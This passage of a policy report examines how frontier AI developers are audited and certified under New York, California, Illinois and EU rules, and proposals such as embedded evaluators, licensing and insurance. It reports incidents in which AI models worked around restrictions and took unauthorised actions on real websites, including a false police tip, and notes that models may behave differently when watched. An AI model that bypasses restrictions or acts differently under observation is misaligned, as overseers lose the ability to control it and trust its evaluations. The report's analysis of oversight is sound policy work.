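This most weakens certificates about how the model will choose to behave, such as a finding that it won't deceive its users. It probably matters less for separate programs that screen requests, since these don't depend on the model's choices. It doesn't affect findings about whether managers followed their release procedure, which an auditor can check from records and interviews. A non-expert can therefore ask whether a certificate relies on what the model did while someone was watching, and give it less weight if so.

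### An audit law that produced few audits

A rule requiring audits can also fail before anyone tests anything. New York City was among the first places to require outside audits of an AI product, and its record is discouraging. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring and promotion. Employers must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias each year, and must post a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law relies on publicity, as restaurant grades do, and doesn't require the tool to pass.

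For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates, searching as a job seeker would. The students found 18 reports and 13 notices.

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Many may have used no such software, and those that did could decide that a human still made the real decision, which would put the tool outside the law. Employers with embarrassing figures have the strongest motive to decide this. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell an employer with nothing to audit from one that has ignored the rule. Silence is uninformative for much the same reason as in Dye's model of disclosure, where a seller hiding bad results looks the same as one with no results.

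Official enforcement did little to fill the gap. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city department responsible. The department had received only two complaints in two years. This is unsurprising, because rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved, and three quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline did not reach the right office. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

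A missing audit would be easier to spot in frontier AI, because only a few well-known companies build such models. But if developers can decide which models or internal versions are covered, the same ambiguity will arise within each company. New York's experience suggests requiring companies to file a statement even when they believe a rule doesn't apply to them, and to explain why. Someone could then check the explanation, and failing to file would be a clear violation.

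### A false tip that went unnoticed

Audits also depend on companies noticing what their own models do. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed a group of such incidents on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and internal work, its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

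The tip did little harm because the police system marked it as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The police called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to *Fortune*'s *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The delay in discovering the incidents matters more than the tip. A rule that requires companies to report an incident within days of discovering it does nothing to shorten the weeks before discovery. A certifier that had examined only the public product would have had no reason to look for the incidents, since they happened in testing and internal use. Even outside evaluators who work inside a company find mainly what they came to look for. METR had staff at Anthropic from mid-August, before the company disclosed the tip, but they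 were there to measure the pace of research.

An auditor could test a company fairly for this kind of failure. With the company's agreement, the auditor could have a model take a harmless but forbidden action, such as submitting a form on a website the auditor controls, without telling the staff who monitor the logs. It would then record how many days passed before anyone reported the action. Legislators could understand this number and compare it between companies, and developers could not easily improve it except by watching their models more closely.

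## What current laws and proposals leave to the public and what to auditors

None of the four main sets of rules for frontier developers, from California, New York, Illinois and the European Union, requires such a test. They rely mostly on what companies report about themselves. Only Illinois requires every large developer to hire an outside auditor each year, starting in 2028.

### What the texts require

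The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) inspired two other state laws, the New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), both of which take effect on 1 January 2027. All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They focus on catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

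The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. In the table, "safety framework" means a company's written plan for managing catastrophic risk.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must publish | Its safety framework; for each new model, summaries of the risk assessments, their results and the part outsiders played | The same, with the framework "in detail" | The same, plus a summary of each yearly audit and a redacted copy of the report | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
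| What goes only to government | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months; critical incidents within 15 days | The same summaries; critical incidents within 72 hours | The same as in New York | Full frameworks and model reports; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who checks it | Nobody routinely; the attorney general can sue | Nobody routinely; a state office can make rules, and the attorney general can sue | An outside auditor, every year | The EU's AI Office, and outside evaluators with some exceptions |
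| Who chooses and pays the checker | There is none to choose | Developers share the state office's costs | The company | The company appoints the evaluators; public money funds the AI Office |
| What outsiders learn of the result | Anonymised yearly figures on incidents, from 2027 | The same, from 2028 | The redacted audit report; anonymised yearly figures on incidents, from 2029 | Whatever the company's summaries include |

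*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the thinking behind California's SB 53. Acting early could lock in ineffective rules, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks. The state therefore lets companies design their own precautions, makes them disclose their evidence, and relies on government bodies to verify it. But SB 53 does little to make verification possible, because the state's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries and incident reports but has no power to inspect a company's records or test its models. An employee is probably the state's best chance of learning that a published statement is false, since the law protects safety staff who report a violation or a serious danger.

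The incident reports cover only critical incidents, which must involve death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police probably met none of these conditions. All three states also exempt incident reports from their public-records laws and will publish only anonymised, combined information, which an insurer can't use to judge any one company.

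New York may later require more. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules.

The EU's regulator, the AI Office, sees much more. Signatories of the Code give it their model reports without redactions, unless a national security law requires them, and the AI Act lets the office test models itself. Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators, except when a model is at least as safe as a comparable one already assessed, or when they have searched properly and found nobody qualified. A company that uses either exception must justify it to the AI Office, but the Code doesn't clearly require the company to tell the public.

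### What an Illinois auditor will check

Illinois was the third state to pass a frontier AI safety law and the first to require audits, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The state's House voted 110 to 0 for the bill (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*), and the Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. The law firm Cooley sees the audits as part of a broader shift from transparency to verification (*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

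The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied" with the law's section on safety frameworks, which is a narrower question than whether its models are safe. The framework must describe how the company handles ten subjects, such as setting danger thresholds and securing model weights, but the law sets no minimum strictness for those thresholds. A company could therefore pass by following a weak plan, much as the 737 MAX apparently met the regulations.

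The same section also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. To check this properly, an auditor will have to compare the company's public safety claims with its internal records. METR compared Anthropic's public and private estimates of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Such a comparison may be the most useful part of the audit for non-experts, who can read the claims but not the records.

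The law entitles auditors to "all materials reasonably necessary", including the full versions of everything the company publishes in redacted form. The company may require auditors to read everything on its premises and forbid them to copy documents or take notes. The law doesn't expressly entitle them to interview staff or test a model, although Chiodo considers access to people the main thing an auditor needs.

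Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety. They don't need a licence. The company hires and pays the auditor, but payment can't depend on the audit's result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The law doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether it would forbid a consulting contract like the one Arthur Andersen had with Enron while auditing it. The law would apparently allow a rival developer to own part of the auditor.

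The company can also change auditors every year without explaining why. In Gujarat, pollution auditors became far more honest when someone other than the company they audited chose and paid them, rechecked their work and rewarded accuracy, but Illinois requires none of these measures. The company has to publish only after it receives the audit report, so if it dismissed the auditor before then, it might have nothing to publish.

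A company that skips the audit can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue. It is also about the least that Brundage and colleagues expect an audit at the second of their four assurance levels to cost. With fines this small, the threat of embarrassment will probably do more to make companies comply.

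The report will contain much of what a non-expert needs, including the auditor's methods, the kinds of information the auditor reviewed, any conflicts of interest and any material departures from the law. But the company publishes the report, writes the summary and makes the redactions. It may redact only what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the type of redaction and the reason for it, as far as secrecy allows.

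The state also receives the redacted copy, and the law doesn't require the company to show officials the full report. The auditor may therefore be the only outsider who can tell whether a redaction was justified. The next year's auditor could check, because the audit covers the section containing the redaction rule, but that would be a year later and the auditor might be the same one. Illinois could largely solve the problem by requiring companies to give the attorney general the full report in confidence, as the EU requires for model reports.

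### Embedded evaluators and the right to redact

Companies' control over redactions is also one of the main objections to embedded evaluators. In September 2026, Dario Amodei urged AI companies to slow down and proposed placing outside evaluators inside them to confirm that they did. At Anthropic, the evaluators would get access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings, subject to redaction.

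Chiodo called Amodei's view of the task "extremely naive". He objected to the redactions and told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise in every role on the development team, because a role missing from the audit team "can't be audited". A visiting team of two or three people would fall far short of that. They could still answer a narrow question well, but verifying a slowdown is a broad question, because a company could slow the work the evaluators see and speed up other work.

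Embedding outsiders lets them learn things they could not learn otherwise, as METR did from Anthropic's private risk report, but it risks what Edwards called "cultural capture". The American nuclear regulator has long stationed inspectors at each plant, and it limits how many years they can stay at one site to keep them objective. It had inspectors at Davis-Besse while the hole in the reactor vessel was growing. They had better access than any visitor but did not prevent the failure, though there is no sign that friendship with the staff was to blame.

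To reduce the risk of capture, people who have never met the AI company's staff could review the embedded team's conclusions. Andersen had specialists in a similar role, but Enron got one of them removed, so the AI company must have no say in who does the review.

Amodei's promise not to redact a finding just because it is unfavourable is a real concession, but it depends on the company's motive, which outsiders can't observe. A company can honestly call a paragraph a trade secret and also be glad to remove it. The evaluator can say whether the missing material affects the conclusion, as METR and SecureBio do. An arbitrator can settle disputes, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, or a regulator can read the full version.

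Evaluators could also publish how many of the redacted findings, and how many of the published ones, were unfavourable to the company. Suppose 15 of 20 redacted findings were unfavourable, compared with 6 of 30 published ones. Some of that gap might be legitimate, because the most dangerous findings are often the ones attackers could use. But a legislator could understand the two figures and would have good reason to ask for an explanation.

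A California bill would place state-assigned evaluators inside developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. The bill, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), was introduced as AB 1 on 7 December 2026 and has not become law. It would also require all frontier developers to assess catastrophic risk before using a model internally and before releasing it.

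The bill would also widen the definition of a critical incident and require reports within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. Bauer-Kahan argues that nobody can tell whether SB 53 covered this year's incidents, including an attack by an OpenAI model on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The public knows about such incidents largely because companies chose to report them. If the state assigned evaluators, companies could not pick lenient ones, but evaluators could still grow too close to the company staff they see every day.

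### Private regulators and the federal bills

Several proposals would give private organisations more responsibility than an Illinois auditor has. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposes "regulatory markets", in which governments set the safety outcomes and license private regulators, and AI developers must buy oversight from one of them. Dean Ball, a policy writer who now works at OpenAI, argued for a similar scheme, which the nonprofit Fathom turned into model legislation. The private bodies are usually called independent verification organisations. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* summarises supporters' argument that these organisations are closer to the technology than any government agency and that competition makes them keep their standards current.

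It is doubtful that competition among certifiers would help the public. It does so only if the customers want strict verification, and here the customers are the developers. Lizzeri found that competing certifiers could reveal everything, but Becker and Milbourn's study of credit ratings suggested that more competition had made the ratings less informative.

The main federal proposal of this kind is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed verification organisations to audit how they manage risk and report to federal overseers. In September OpenAI endorsed parts of the bill, including the audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that this was the first time the company had supported a federal requirement for outside assessment.

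Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. If the final wording covered SB 315, it could remove the only state requirement for yearly audits.

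Some states are experimenting more cautiously. Connecticut's pilot scheme lets a state department approve up to five verification organisations, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it from liability. This could encourage companies to seek certification, but the least careful might look for a certificate that is easy to get. Judges could reduce that risk by asking what the certifier had examined before giving its certificate any weight.

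### What a licence would add

Virginia has told a state commission to study how to license AI auditors, and California has begun to regulate them. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes two laws signed on 9 September. SB 813 creates a framework for verification organisations, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. The register must exist by 1 January 2029. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that from that date only registered auditors may carry out the audits AB 1405 covers, which assess the internal controls, processes or systems that companies need to comply with state law.

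During 2028, Illinois will require audits without requiring the auditors to be licensed. California will have registered auditors in 2029, but SB 53 doesn't require frontier developers to hire one.

A licence can't show that its holder judges safety well if nobody agrees on what good judgment involves. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend, and finds little agreement about the key risks. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk in the United States is a voluntary one from the national standards agency.

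Even without a technical standard, a licensing body can check who owns an auditor, who its other clients are, whether it can keep secrets and whether it keeps proper records. It can also withdraw the licence from an auditor that lied or skipped the work. California's standards for independence and integrity are therefore a sensible place to start. But people may take "registered" to mean "competent", the same kind of misunderstanding that the Digital Trust Label produced.

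If anyone may certify, a developer can always find somebody who will, and nobody can expel a bad certifier. But open entry also lets in newcomers who might find flaws in accepted methods. Goldman observed that credentials reflect agreement with an established authority, so a licence based on today's benchmarks could shut out the people best placed to criticise those benchmarks. Certifiers should therefore need a licence only to issue verdicts that have legal effect. Anyone should be free to test a public product and publish the results.

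The Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, opposed both California laws because they would create rules for one state while national and international standards were still developing. Conflicting state rules would burden developers, but they could reduce that burden by agreeing on a standard themselves. The response to the hoverboard fires suggests that companies can do this quickly when buyers insist on it.

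How much a licence achieves also depends on who picks the auditor. Suppose there are ten auditors, six careful and four lax, with the pass rates used earlier. A developer with an unsound claim knows which ones are lax and goes to one of them if it can. The table shows how probable a non-expert should think it is that a claim is sound after it passes, starting from a probability of 0.70.

| Certifiers allowed to work | The developer chooses | A regulator assigns one at random |
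|---|---|---|
| Six careful and four lax, with no licence | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Six careful and one lax, with a fairly good licence | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Six careful, with a perfect licence | 0.92 | 0.92 |

If developers choose their own certifiers, a licensing system that removes three of the four lax ones achieves nothing, because the last one gets all the unsound claims. If a regulator assigns certifiers at random, each lax one removed makes a pass more informative. Random assignment without licensing works better than fairly good licensing that lets developers choose. The example is harsh in assuming that developers know exactly which certifiers are lax. A public list of who audited whom would also help readers notice if doubtful clients all went to the same firm. But a legislature with limited time should probably settle who assigns auditors before it designs a licence.

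### Insurers and a public inspector

LawAI objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own verification organisations, and proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. The developer would still pay, through its premium, but an insurer that misjudged the risk would lose its own money. UL began similarly, with money from fire insurers. An insurer also has reason to keep following what happens after the policy starts, whereas an auditor's job often ends with the report.

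Insurance works less well for the largest disasters because a policy has a limit. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing a $200 million loss and a 0.1% chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe. A policy that pays up to $1 billion could cover all of the smaller loss but only 1% of the catastrophe.

| | Expected loss to everyone, per year | Expected cost to the insurer, per year |
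|---|---|---|
| The smaller loss | $2 million | $2 million |
| The catastrophe | $100 million | $1 million |
| Total | $102 million | $3 million |

The insurer bears about 3% of the expected loss. If a $1 million audit led to changes that halved the chance of the catastrophe, it would reduce total losses by an average of $50 million a year, but the insurer's by only $500,000. An insurer looking only at its own costs would not pay for that audit, but it would have good reason to investigate the smaller, more frequent loss. Compulsory insurance could therefore improve the everyday safety of AI products while doing little about the risks these laws were written for. A legislature could require a much higher limit, but then it might find no insurer willing to sell the policy.

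Insurers would also need someone to examine the models, and they might all hire the same few evaluators. But these evaluators would at least work for a client that loses money when their assessments are too generous.

Brundage and colleagues propose a public body to audit the auditors. It could re-examine a sample of completed audits rather than every model. The American accounting board offers an encouraging precedent, since audit quality seems to have improved where it could inspect. The public body could also plant flaws to measure how often auditors wrongly pass a flawed model, which private auditors have little reason to do.

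New York and Illinois will both charge large developers a share of the cost of administering their laws. Illinois could collect audit fees in the same way and choose the auditors itself, which would bring its system much closer to the one that worked in Gujarat. That would require amending SB 315, which has each company retain its own auditor.

### The fact to publish under each design

A non-expert who can learn only one fact about each arrangement should ask for one that shows its weakest point. Readers need no technical knowledge to understand the facts in the table.

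| Design | The fact a non-expert most needs | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Publication without an audit (California, New York) | How many published claims officials compared with internal records, and how many were false | Whether anyone checks |
| An auditor hired by the company (Illinois) | Which auditors the company approached or dismissed first | Whether it shopped for a verdict |
| Outside evaluation with exceptions (EU Code) | Whether the company used an exception, and which one | Whether an outsider tested this model at all |
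| Embedded evaluators (Amodei) | Whether the evaluators think the redactions change the conclusion | Whether the public version misleads |
| State-assigned evaluators (ASSURE Act) | How often companies have had an evaluator replaced | Whether the state really chooses |
| Evaluators without a licence (Anthropic's draft) | Which of the evaluator's past passes proved wrong | Whether it has earned any trust |
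| Licensed verification organisations (Hadfield, Fathom, FRONTIER Act) | The share of planted flaws that each one found | Whether the licence reflects skill |
| A public body that audits the auditors (Brundage and colleagues) | How often it overturned an auditor's conclusion | How reliable the auditors are |
| Compulsory insurance (LawAI) | The most the insurer could lose, after any losses it has passed to other insurers | How much it has at stake |

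Companies, evaluators or insurers would already have most of these facts, so publishing them would cost little. But a government would have to pay for the checks of published claims, the planted flaws and the re-examined audits before there were any results to publish.
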